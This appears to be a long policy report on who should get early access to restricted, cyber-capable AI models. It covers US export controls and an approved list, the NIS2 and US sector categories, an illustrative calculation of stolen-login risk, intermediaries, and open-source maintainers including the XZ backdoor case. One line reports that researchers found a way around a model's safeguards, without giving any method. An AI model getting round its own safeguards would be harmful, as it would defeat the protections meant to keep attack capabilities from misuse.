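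Another reason is that the government is responsible to voters. If criminals used a restricted model to shut down hospitals, the government would have to deal with the consequences, and voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company as saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, also finds security review before release reasonable in principle, since governments have reviewed technologies with civilian and military uses for decades. But neither Anthropic nor De Mooy endorses letting the government choose a model's users, which is a different power from blocking an unsafe model.

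Officials can name organisations much faster than they can write a general rule. CISA has been working on its CIRCIA reporting rule since 2022. The Commerce Department approved more than 100 organisations for Mythos 5 two weeks after restricting the model. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wants essential services to get the best technology "as quickly as possible" without a uniform "top-down regulatory regime", according to MeriTalk's *Cairncross*.

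### The executive order of June 2

President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, applies its early-access arrangements to any "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The decision rests on a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, so a hospital can't tell in advance whether the order will cover a new model.

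The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly select the partners who get early access. An earlier draft, from May, allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted only 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A longer window gives officials more time to test the model and protect federal systems, but defenders outside the federal government have to wait longer for access.

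The order never defines a trusted partner. It gives only the purpose of early access, which is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". A power company, a security vendor and the maintainer of an encryption library could all fit that purpose. The order sets no number of partners and no way to apply, and it doesn't mention the sixteen sectors. It also creates no enforceable right, so an organisation that officials leave out can't sue under it. Wilson Sonsini's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* warns that selected organisations may have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep working with the government.

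The order's best-known examples of critical infrastructure, "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities", come from a separate provision, under which the Department of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, must issue directives and guidance that help such operators get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These are mostly small organisations that a 100-million-person measure of reach would miss. But the order doesn't make them trusted partners, and CISA could satisfy this provision by helping a rural hospital get an ordinary scanning service.

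Small operators might gain more from another part of the order, which sets up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were to form it with AI companies and infrastructure operators who volunteered. It would coordinate searches for vulnerabilities, check the findings and help distribute patches in order of priority. A local utility could benefit without having access to a restricted model, provided it installed the patches.

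The order also bars reading its framework as authority to require licences for new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department instead used export law to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic.

### How Mythos 5 came to have an approved list

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or to Fable 5, the version for general use. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited in his letter the risk that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries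 of concern would use the models.

Anthropic said it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice. By June 13 it had switched off both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). American defenders therefore lost access too, though the order was about foreigners.

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter that Lutnick sent on June 26, after two weeks of talks. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in the letter's "Annex A" or to their foreign employees, and its own foreign employees could use the model too. The restrictions stayed in place for all other organisations, and Fable 5 remained restricted for everyone. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any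 time", so he could remove a hospital that had done nothing wrong.

The annex exempted Anthropic from a licensing duty but didn't require it to serve anyone. An organisation still needed an account and Anthropic's agreement. Legally, an American company with no foreign staff might not have needed the exemption, since the June 12 letter was aimed at foreign nationals. But organisations outside the annex had no access, because Anthropic restored the model only to the approved group.

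On June 30 a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Lutnick said his department had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026), but this statement doesn't explain what had changed technically. Even after the requirement ended, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as cleared for release to US organisations, while Fable 5 returned worldwide.

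| Organisation | June 12 to 25 | June 26 to 30 | From July 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US organisation in Annex A | Neither model, once Anthropic had shut them down | Mythos 5, as Anthropic restored it | Mythos 5, and Fable 5 as it returned |
| US organisation outside Annex A | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5 as it returned, and Mythos 5 if Anthropic admitted it |
| European hospital | Neither model | Neither model | Fable 5 as it returned |

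By August 21 Anthropic was again widening access to Mythos 5 through its own programmes, including its product Claude Security. The annex mattered for only four days, but it showed that the government could compile a list of named recipients and make a developer wait for it.

### GPT-5.6 and its first 20 partners

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 partners, on the same day as Lutnick's second letter. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Washington had approved the partners under the June order. OpenAI described this more mildly, saying that the government had asked for a limited start and that the company had shared the partners' participation with officials. That leaves open whether officials picked the names, vetoed some of them or only received a list. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term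 step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

According to De Mooy, the restricted start lasted two weeks. OpenAI faced no published licence requirement like Anthropic's, so the arrangement was legally voluntary. But OpenAI had good reason to cooperate, because its main American competitor had just had to withdraw two models. Officials could therefore influence the choice of recipients without formal power to approve them.

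### The missing criteria

Semafor reports that the Mythos 5 list contained more than 100 US institutions, including government agencies and major companies. *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that Anthropic described them as organisations that "operate and defend critical infrastructure". GovConWire notes that the Commerce Department did not give the number of organisations or the criteria it had used.

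None of the published accounts shows that officials used a legal designation. The accounts don't mention the sixteen sectors as a test, the section 9 list or the list of systemically important entities, though officials may have consulted those lists privately. Techzine reports that many of the approved organisations were already members of Project Glasswing, so the government may have started with Anthropic's existing partners and added or removed names. If so, Anthropic still made much of the original selection, and the classified knowledge that supports the case for government choice may have affected only a few cases.

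The argument that a government can see across sectors depends on how well it consults before each decision, and there is also some reason to doubt how widely it consulted here. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that the June 12 restrictions had not gone through a review by several agencies (S&P Global, 2026). He added that the law didn't require one. His answer was about the restrictions, not the annex, so other agencies may have helped to choose the names.

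The framework the June order called for could have settled the criteria. A White House official confirmed on August 3 that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It covers closed models with advanced cyber capabilities and reportedly leaves out open ones, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had seen a draft and sent joint comments, but the hospitals and utilities that might want to become trusted partners had no public draft to comment on.

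The text of the White House framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* called membership of the trusted partner programme possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although companies outside the administration had little idea how it worked. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had already asked four agencies for the framework's text, participants, legal basis and terms of participation. It then sued for these records, and its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argues that their value "is measured in weeks".

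On December 3, officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord and agreed dates for hiring auditors and setting up internal controls. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports no discussion at that meeting of who should get early access. Six months after the order, a rural hospital still had no public test for whether it could become a trusted partner.

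### Objections and official replies

Techzine reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accepted that new models may need extensive safety testing but objected to the government deciding which organisations get them. OpenAI has a commercial interest in keeping that decision, but it is sensible to separate testing a model from choosing its recipients. The NSA may be the best judge of how well a model attacks a network, while OpenAI may know more about whether a particular company's security team can use it.

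Lawyers questioned the government's power to impose the June controls in the first place. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies several steps in the government's reasoning that had no precedent:

- Export law covers "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The June 12 letter treated the AI model itself as the controlled item without identifying what else it was needed for.
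- The letter treated using a model over the internet as an export. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't one if no technology or source code changes hands.
- A bill before Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that it didn't already have that power.
- The rule on military intelligence users is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, but the letter applied to every foreign national in the world.

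The law firm Mayer Brown also sees some support for the government's position. It says the models' reported offensive abilities give a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, and that Commerce may have meant to reach only models with such abilities. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June 12 order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, so the court may never rule on that question.

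These arguments affect the approved list, Annex A, which had force because everyone outside it still needed a licence. If Commerce had no power to require a licence for remote use, the annex exempted organisations from a rule that should not have applied. The government could still have recommended 100 organisations to Anthropic, but Anthropic would have been free to serve others.

De Mooy objects to the procedure. Without published criteria, researchers and small companies have no basis for requesting access, while large companies can negotiate. She calls this industrial policy without accountability. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* goes further, accusing the administration of using its regulatory powers to play companies off against each other and of retaliating against AI companies that refused some uses of their technology.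 This doesn't prove that officials chose the Mythos 5 recipients unfairly, but no outsider can rule it out without knowing who was refused and why.

A government can publish its eligibility criteria while keeping information about threats secret. De Mooy points out that governments have long published technical thresholds in export rules, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping their methods of assessment classified. An access programme could similarly announce that it accepts, for example, water utilities and suppliers of industrial control software that pass a security audit, and still refuse one of them on classified grounds. The refused applicant would know that it met the public criteria, and an official with security clearance could review the refusal. Five Democratic senators asked in August for a public framework and an explanation of how developers could appeal. Such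 an appeal would help OpenAI or Anthropic but would not necessarily help an operator left off the list.

Officials have mostly replied by talking about speed and legal authority. Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, told Semafor that the department had worked diligently to protect security and American leadership "in just two weeks". Kessler maintained that the law required no wider review. Neither explained how the department chose the organisations in the annex.

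### ENISA's wait for Mythos

ENISA's experience shows how little a foreign government's designation can achieve. As the EU's cybersecurity agency, it had about as strong a claim to access as any applicant. But Anthropic did not offer it access to Mythos until late May 2026, and in July it was still waiting while the EU negotiated the terms. Confirmation that it was testing the model came on September 10, more than three months after the offer.

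US export controls account for less than three weeks of that wait. The rest of the wait shows that official status doesn't settle the practical terms of access, such as who may use the model and how they must protect it. The delay also used up a good part of the defenders' head start.

By the time testing began, Anthropic also had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, available only to a set of US organisations. This excluded both ENISA and the UK's AI Security Institute, although the institute had tested many American models before release. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the companies are American and the administration wanted to secure US systems first.

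That reason makes sense for a US official, who answers to American voters, but it counts against relying on one government to choose recipients for everyone. An attacker can exploit a flaw in a widely used router in Lisbon as easily as in Chicago. enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend Mythos 5.1 to more partners in the US and abroad as soon as possible.

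### Why NIS2 status stops at the border

NIS2 binds a Portuguese hospital, but it doesn't require a San Francisco company such as Anthropic to sell the hospital anything. The Commission's planned Blueprint would not change this, because it is only guidance.

Whether US export law requires a licence depends on what is being exported, who will receive it and how they might use it. A foreign government's view that a hospital is essential might help persuade an American official to grant a licence, but it doesn't remove the requirement. The June 26 letter therefore had an odd result. A Portuguese engineer at a listed American bank could use Mythos 5, but the same engineer could not have used it at a large hospital in Lisbon, even though the hospital was an essential entity under EU law.

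The EU could in theory require developers by law to serve its essential entities. If the US then restricted exports again, Anthropic would have to break either EU or US law or stop offering the model in Europe. An American exemption for named operators in allied countries, much like the one for Annex A, would be more workable. European authorities would have to give the US government the names, and they might reasonably hesitate, since their registers could also help an attacker choose targets. The exemption would not guarantee access to the newest models. Anthropic was holding back Mythos 5.1 in coordination with the US government more than two months after the export controls had ended, so a European operator could need the government's informal approval as well as a legal exemption.

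## Whether designated operators can use the access safely

Suppose a hospital in Lisbon had every approval it needed, and a developer gave it access to a restricted model because the hospital is an essential entity. Its staff would still have to run the model, judge its findings and protect the login from attackers. The designation shows that people would suffer if the hospital failed, but it reveals very little about the staff who look after the hospital's network, including how many there are.

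The legal categories are also far larger than any group that developers have given access so far. By September 2026, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak, about ten times the membership of Project Glasswing in June. The usual estimate is that NIS2 covers about 160,000 entities, eighty times the Daybreak figure.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows why the number of members matters. Its inputs are invented. Suppose each admitted organisation has a 0.5% chance of losing control of its access in any one year, perhaps because someone steals a login or an employee misuses one. Suppose also that the losses are independent, so a loss at one organisation makes a loss at another no more likely. Each organisation then has a 99.5% chance of getting through the year safely. For N organisations, the chance of at least one loss is:

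1 − (1 − 0.005)^N

| Organisations admitted | Roughly the size of | Chance of at least one loss in a year | Average number of losses in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Project Glasswing in April 2026 | 22% | 0.25 |
| 200 | Project Glasswing in June 2026 | 63% | 1 |
| 2,000 | Daybreak in September 2026 | Over 99.9% | 10 |
| 160,000 | The usual estimate for NIS2 | Practically certain | 800 |

With more than a few hundred members, at least one loss is likely, so the average number of losses is the more useful figure. A year may also be too long a period to consider, since open-weight models might catch up sooner. Over six months at the same rate, the chance of at least one loss is about 12% for 50 organisations, 39% for 200 and 99% for 2,000.

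### What the assumptions hide

The calculation assumes that all organisations are equally careful. Suppose 50 well-defended organisations each have a 0.1% yearly chance of a loss, so the chance of at least one loss in the group is about 5%. Adding 150 equally well-defended organisations raises that chance to 18%. Adding 150 poorly defended ones, each with a 2% chance of a loss, raises it to 95%. So the kind of organisation a developer admits can matter more than the number, and a legal category includes both careful and careless organisations.

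Losses aren't independent either, because organisations share suppliers. If 300 hospitals use the same login service, one break-in there could expose all 300 accounts in an afternoon. For the same average number of losses, sharing suppliers makes a year with any loss less likely than the formula suggests, but it makes a bad year much worse.

The harm from a stolen login depends on how long attackers can use it. Suppose a programme with 200 members loses one login a year and takes 90 days to notice, giving attackers 90 days of use. At the same rate, a programme with 2,000 members would lose ten logins a year, but if it noticed each theft within a day, attackers would get only about ten days of use in total. Good monitoring could therefore make the larger programme safer.

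But a thief may be able to do damage within a day. With its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra typically finished the UK's Zero Energy test in less time than that. Monitoring is also harder when the legitimate user's job is to attack systems, because a thief's requests may look much the same. Organisations that Anthropic has exempted from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models can use its verification programme internally without any retention, which would leave fewer records to examine after a theft.

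Weaker tiers change the result more than anything else. In OpenAI's internal test, Daybreak Blue barely increased the share of advanced cyber requests that a general model completed, while a specialised model with Red access completed nearly all of them. By that measure, one stolen Red login would give a thief a great deal that the public lacks, while even ten Blue logins would add little. The 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces include both tiers, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't give how many are in each.

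OpenAI has already used legal status to grant access to its weaker tier, Blue. A week after announcing its $1 billion subsidy, it promised to approve every verified government entity for Blue at half the commercial price. Government bodies can also request Red, but they pay full price and aren't approved automatically. This division seems sensible, because misjudging a town council's security does little harm if the council has only Blue.

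The formula also leaves out the harm that refusing access can do. If a developer turns a hospital away, the hospital may leave open a vulnerability it would otherwise have found, and attackers may find it without stealing anyone's login. At the June panel where Vaibhav Garg called for a public process, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, estimated that China was three to six months behind the United States. If he is right, a stolen login becomes less useful to Chinese attackers each month, while the unpatched vulnerability remains just as useful.

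### What the work demands of a small operator

If the 30-person water company gets access and uses the model to scan its network, it might get a list of 40 possible weaknesses. Someone has to check which are real. Deciding which of those matter most takes knowledge of both computers and pumps. The company can fix some problems itself, for example by changing a default password or disconnecting a controller from the internet, but it has to wait for suppliers to patch flaws in their software.

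Installing the patch may be the hardest step. Water and power companies rely on operational technology, the controllers, control software and industrial networks that run physical equipment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids*, notes that operators often can't take these systems offline to patch them, so known flaws can stay open for years. A faulty patch could also interrupt the water supply. If a company scans its network but can't patch it, it has a list of flaws that an attacker could use, and it has to guard that list as carefully as its login for the AI.

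Even capable organisations can find more vulnerabilities than they can fix. The roughly 50 initial Glasswing partners found over 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities within weeks, according to IDM's *Anthropic Expands AI Cyber Defence Program to ANZ*. That averages about 200 each. The partners included Apple and Microsoft, which employ large security teams. A water company would find fewer vulnerabilities because it writes little software, but it may have nobody whose main job is to deal with them.

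Small and rural telecoms providers face similar limits, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the shortage of people and skills affects them most. Jay Harmon, who runs the consultancy BorderHawk, warned the June panel that attackers can use AI to harm these providers without first getting inside their networks. Amy Robertson, an engineer at the defence contractor MITRE, thought the 30-day window in the June 2 executive order might be enough to identify some of the worst problems, but not to prepare defenders for them. She advised giving early access to organisations that can act on the findings and share what they learn.

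Some public power companies are still working out how good their security is. The American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, launched a programme funded by the Department of Energy to assess its members' office and industrial systems. S&P Global reports that the association extended the application deadline from June 30 through July so more utilities could take part. A utility at this stage would probably gain more from the assessment than from a model that finds obscure flaws.

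OpenAI groups small hospitals and community banks with operators that have limited staff and budgets, but the two have different problems. A hospital may have to schedule patches around patient care. A community bank may depend on an outside company for the software that runs its accounts, so it could scan its own network but would need that company's cooperation to fix the software. OpenAI and Harmon both have a reason to stress the need, since OpenAI sells the remedy and Harmon advises the kind of operator he described. Their account is still plausible, because many of the IT service providers in ENISA's survey apply patches slowly even though patching is part of their business.

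There is also some evidence that operators can do this work with help. After recent attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with Daybreak access and technical assistance. The company reports that teams reviewed code and settings, confirmed findings, developed patches and checked the fixes without interrupting water service. The announcement doesn't give the number of utilities involved or the share of the work done by OpenAI's staff.

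Operators also have to guard the access, which is a separate problem from using it. Anthropic says applicants to its programme have to attest to the security controls for the tier they want. A small utility might sign in good faith without having anyone who can check that those controls are in place, whereas a large bank can ask its auditors first.

### Small firms in no listed sector

The legal categories distinguish small operators from small businesses in general. The 30-person water company belongs to a listed sector and falls outside NIS2 only because of its size, so a lower size threshold would cover it.

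Accountancy is in neither NIS2 annex, so lowering the size threshold wouldn't bring in a practice with twelve staff. The line is less clear in the United States because the sixteen critical-infrastructure sectors cover most companies. But the practice probably has no code of its own to scan, and most of its protection comes from the suppliers of its browser and accounting software, which find flaws and send out updates. Giving those suppliers early access would help the practice more than giving it access directly.

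Another twelve-person firm might write the appointment software for 400 clinics. It could use the model to fix its own code, which would protect every clinic that installed the fixes. NIS2 doesn't list software development as such, so it may not cover the firm, even if it covers many of the firm's customers. An AI developer that considered only operators for early access would therefore miss this firm.

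OpenAI's subsidy illustrates this difference. It gives priority to water systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, and community and regional banks. It also includes nonprofits, open-source maintainers and "other organizations with limited security resources". Either of the twelve-person firms could apply under that last phrase, but neither could be sure of qualifying.

### Passing the help through someone else

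Supporters of the legal categories can reply that operators don't need to handle the model themselves. A security company, equipment supplier, sector body or national agency could use it for them. That intermediary would be the user, and the operator would benefit from safer systems.

Some intermediaries already exist. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) describes Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that connects under-resourced water utilities in Texas with security companies. The companies provide free cybersecurity and AI tools, so even a utility that couldn't afford to hire them can take part. When the pilot began in August 2026, at least 12 states were responding to suspected Iranian cyberattacks.

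National agencies can play the same role. The Indian Express reported in June that India's centre for protecting critical information infrastructure and its national response team had asked for access to Mythos to look for flaws in banking and power systems, and that both were understood to have received it. Anthropic did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Gives Ukraine Daybreak AI Tools to Defend Critical Infrastructure* that OpenAI gave Ukraine access to Daybreak in September. Ukraine's digital ministry uses it to defend civilian systems, so power and water companies can benefit without each applying to OpenAI.

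Intermediaries reduce the number of logins that attackers could steal, but they also concentrate the risk. Suppose 11 companies serve 500 operators each, and every organisation again has a 0.5% yearly chance of losing control of any login it holds. If all 5,500 operators had their own logins, they would lose an average of 27.5 a year. With only 11 logins, one would be lost about every 18 years on average. But if a break-in at an intermediary also exposes all its customers, the average number of exposed operators is still 27.5 a year. The public is safer because attackers get hold of far fewer attack tools, but the operators are safer only if the intermediary guards its systems better than they would have guarded their own.

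### OpenAI's subsidy and the MS-ISAC pilot

OpenAI announced Daybreak for Frontline Defenders on September 3, 2026, a week after it and more than 100 other companies called for wider access to AI defences. OpenAI committed $1 billion, starting in the United States, and aimed for recipients to use it within six months. Recipients get subsidised access to Daybreak models, training and technical support. Partner companies provide some of the help through more than 35 products and services that run on OpenAI's models.

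Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. If running the models costs less than their list price, the subsidy costs OpenAI less than $1 billion. The credits also don't pay technicians to install patches, but they can still help a small utility substantially. Divided equally among 10,000 organisations, the fund would provide $100,000 each.

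According to StateScoop, Anthropic is offering American state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in credits altogether, with a maximum of $100,000 for each smaller government. If every recipient took $100,000, the credits would cover 150 of them. The OpenAI programme is far larger, but its announcement gives no amount per organisation and no test for who counts as "eligible", so a rural hospital can see that OpenAI wants to help organisations like it but can't tell whether it will get $500 or $500,000.

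The programme includes a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves thousands of public bodies, including utilities, public hospitals and schools. An initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders will get Daybreak access, guided training, and help checking findings and arranging fixes. The Center for Internet Security (2026), the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, plans to include organisations that vary in size, region and cybersecurity maturity, and to publish guidance and lessons.

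That mix could provide the evidence most needed here. If the Center for Internet Security published how many findings each kind of organisation confirmed and fixed, developers could see whether a small water utility benefits from its own login or does better with a service. But neither organisation's announcement gives the number of participants or promises such figures. The pilot will last six months, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so results may not arrive until well into 2027, when open-weight models could be nearly as capable.

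More recent results come from organisations with much stronger teams. OpenAI reports that ENISA used its models to find four vulnerabilities in software used across EU institutions, and that fixes for all four have been published. It also reports that NATO used up to 300 billion tokens a month. These results show what skilled agencies can do with the models, but they are poor evidence of what a town's waterworks could do.

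### Anthropic's programme for infrastructure defenders

Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which launched on October 8, 2026, works mainly through intermediaries. Anthropic provides its most advanced models, on-site engineers and threat research to companies that already protect operational technology. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) explains that these companies then look for vulnerabilities in their customers' systems and fix them.

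The 11 founding partners include consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte, security companies such as CrowdStrike and Dragos, and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Of these, only the equipment makers can correct a flaw in a controller for every plant that uses it. They also want AI built into the services they sell. Hitachi (2026) describes the programme as integrating Claude into the products of companies that serve infrastructure operators.

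The choice of partners also addresses an earlier complaint. In May, suppliers of operational technology were pressing Anthropic for access because Project Glasswing had started mainly with large technology and finance companies, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). Critical infrastructure relied on their products, but a rule admitting every water and power company would still have excluded many suppliers, because they often aren't operators themselves.

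Anthropic (2026) is fairly modest about what the programme can achieve. It acknowledges that Project Glasswing found many vulnerabilities but hasn't yet reduced cyber risk enough. In *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, Johnson (2026) quotes the company's warning that "critical infrastructure is hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix". The company is starting with a small group of providers to learn which methods work. Some partners were already using Claude to fix vulnerabilities, but the launch reports don't show how many operators had benefited.

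It was also unclear at the launch how partners would test fixes without disrupting a utility's service. Sabin found no answer on whether partners get the models free or who pays for the computing. If operators have to pay, the small ones may get nothing, because a better model won't make Deloitte affordable for a village waterworks that can't afford it today.

### Using the lists to choose beneficiaries

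These programmes differ on who should handle the model, but in most of them legal status or sector membership is a better guide to who needs help than to who should get the strongest tools.

| Arrangement | Who operates the model | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue for governments | The government body | The same body and the public it serves |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | Operators, or partner companies | Operators with limited resources |
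| MS-ISAC pilot | Participants, with training and help | The same participants |
| Critical Infrastructure Defense Program | Security companies, consultancies and equipment makers | Their customers |

A legal list therefore works better for deciding who should benefit from the AI than who should use it. The main reason is that wrongly giving a shopping centre a red-team login may help an attacker, while wrongly offering it a free scan only wastes some money. Legal status can still reasonably qualify an operator for a weak tier such as Blue, and a large bank or electricity company with a good security team can qualify for stronger access on its own evidence.

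Intermediaries tend to serve customers who can pay, and a list of beneficiaries would also help correct that weakness. A developer could require each partner to spend part of its credits on listed operators that aren't its customers, starting with those a regulator considers most at risk. The operators would still need money and staff to install the fixes, so the programme would have to pay for some of that work too.

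Beneficiaries also need some checking. Someone posing as a water company could request a scan and receive a report on the real company's weak points. The NIS2 registers are more useful for this than for choosing users, because they record each organisation's contact details and internet addresses. A national authority could use them to confirm that a request came from the real water company and covered only its own systems, without judging whether anyone there could be trusted with the model.

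## Whether the people who find and fix flaws are on the lists

An AI developer can use a national register to confirm that the 30-person water company is real, but not to find out who wrote the company's software. NIS2 and the US sectors classify organisations mostly by the services they provide. The XZ Utils backdoor shows how many of the people who find, fix and package software a legal list would include.

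### The XZ backdoor, party by party

XZ Utils is a set of open-source file-compression tools included in almost every version of Linux. For years Lasse Collin maintained it largely alone, as an unpaid hobby. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful changes, and by 2023 Jia Tan could publish new versions. Two versions from early 2024 contained a backdoor, hidden code that would have let the holder of a secret key run commands on many machines that accept remote logins. According to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, the backdoor could have given hackers administrative control over millions of systems.

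Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor in March 2024. While testing the database's speed, he noticed that remote logins took about half a second too long. He alerted Debian and other Linux distributions, the projects and companies that package Linux as an installable system, and then published his findings. The distributions withdrew the affected versions, which had mostly reached only test releases, and Collin later published a clean one.

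| Party | Role | NIS2 | US sectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andres Freund | Found the backdoor | Outside as an individual | No place as an individual |
| Microsoft | Employed Freund | Essential entity, as a large cloud provider | Information technology |
| Lasse Collin | Removed the backdoor from XZ | Outside | No clear place |
| Debian, a volunteer project | Withdrew the affected versions | Outside | Arguably information technology |
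| Red Hat, a software company | Warned users of its Fedora system | Covered only if it also provides a listed service, such as cloud computing | Information technology |
| A large hospital running a test release | Went back to an older version | Essential entity | Healthcare and public health |

Microsoft and the hospital are the only clear NIS2 entities here, and the hospital had the least work to do. Microsoft's status would have helped Freund only if the company had given him one of its logins. If he had been a freelancer, he would have had no status. The US sectors are broader because "information technology" is a loose description that a software project can claim to fit, but nobody certifies the claim.

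The XZ flaw was unusual because someone planted it on purpose, but ordinary programming mistakes follow much the same route to a fix, from a finder to a maintainer to the distributions. Freund noticed a half-second delay and found the flaw before the bad versions reached the releases operators normally use, so most operators had no work to do. A list made up only of operators would have left him out.

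### Open-source stewards

NIS2 doesn't cover the volunteers' encryption library, but it does discuss open source in its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles. Recital 52 encourages states to promote open-source security tools, especially for small businesses that can't afford much else. It treats open source as something for organisations to use and doesn't put the people who maintain it on a list.

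The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of hardware and software products, comes closer. It creates a role called the open-source software steward. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose is to give sustained support to the development of specific open-source products intended for commercial activities, and who ensures those products remain viable. The Apache Software Foundation, a nonprofit that supports hundreds of volunteer-run projects, looks like an example.

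Stewards must document a cybersecurity policy that covers secure development and vulnerability handling, and they must cooperate with the authorities that supervise products. They don't face administrative fines if they fail to do so. The Act's vulnerability reporting obligations began on September 11, 2026 (TNW, 2026), but the article that sets out stewards' duties applies only from December 2027.

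Stewardship has some advantages over NIS2 as a category for early access. Stewardship has no size threshold, so a foundation with four staff can qualify. A foundation can also sign a contract with an AI developer, identify its maintainers and give logins to the few who handle security. Its written policy would be some evidence that a vulnerability report will reach someone who can act on it.

But a steward has to be a legal person, and XZ had no foundation. The volunteers who run the encryption library would have to find or form a foundation. The Act doesn't set up a public register of stewards, so each foundation would have to prove its own status. Most of a foundation's maintainers may be volunteers, and an AI developer's terms would have to allow the foundation to share access with them. Steward status could reasonably qualify a foundation to apply, if important projects without a steward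 had another way to apply.

### Help that came without a designation

AI developers have worked with open-source groups without waiting for a legal category to cover them. The Linux Foundation was a launch partner of Project Glasswing. Anthropic gave $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and gave $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Maintainers outside these organisations could ask for access through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source.

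In August 2026 Anthropic added $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers. The grants cover patching live vulnerabilities in widely used projects, automating scans and fixes in ways others can copy, and redesigning software so that whole classes of attack stop working. Anthropic planned to start with a few large grants. The first recipients of OpenAI's $10 million in credits were also specialists: Socket and Semgrep, which work on software supply chains, and the research companies Calif and Trail of Bits.

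Giving credits to specialists is a sensible way to begin because they can use them quickly. But credits only cover use of the model, so volunteers who check proposed patches are still unpaid. The foundations could spend the $4 million they received in donations on people, but that is a small part of the total.

The European Commission plans a Critical Open Source Resilience Campaign to match projects with sponsors and speed up patches for the "most critical" open-source software. A Commission factsheet scheduled a pilot for the last quarter of 2026. Someone will have to decide which projects are the most critical, and the result could be the nearest thing the EU has to a list of important software. An AI developer might find it more useful than a list of stewards, which doesn't exist.

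Anthropic's OSS Scanner, which launched on October 8, is offered directly to projects. Maintainers who enrol get free periodic scans by the company's strongest models, but they never operate the models themselves. The reports explain each suspected flaw, how to reproduce it and, where possible, how to fix it.

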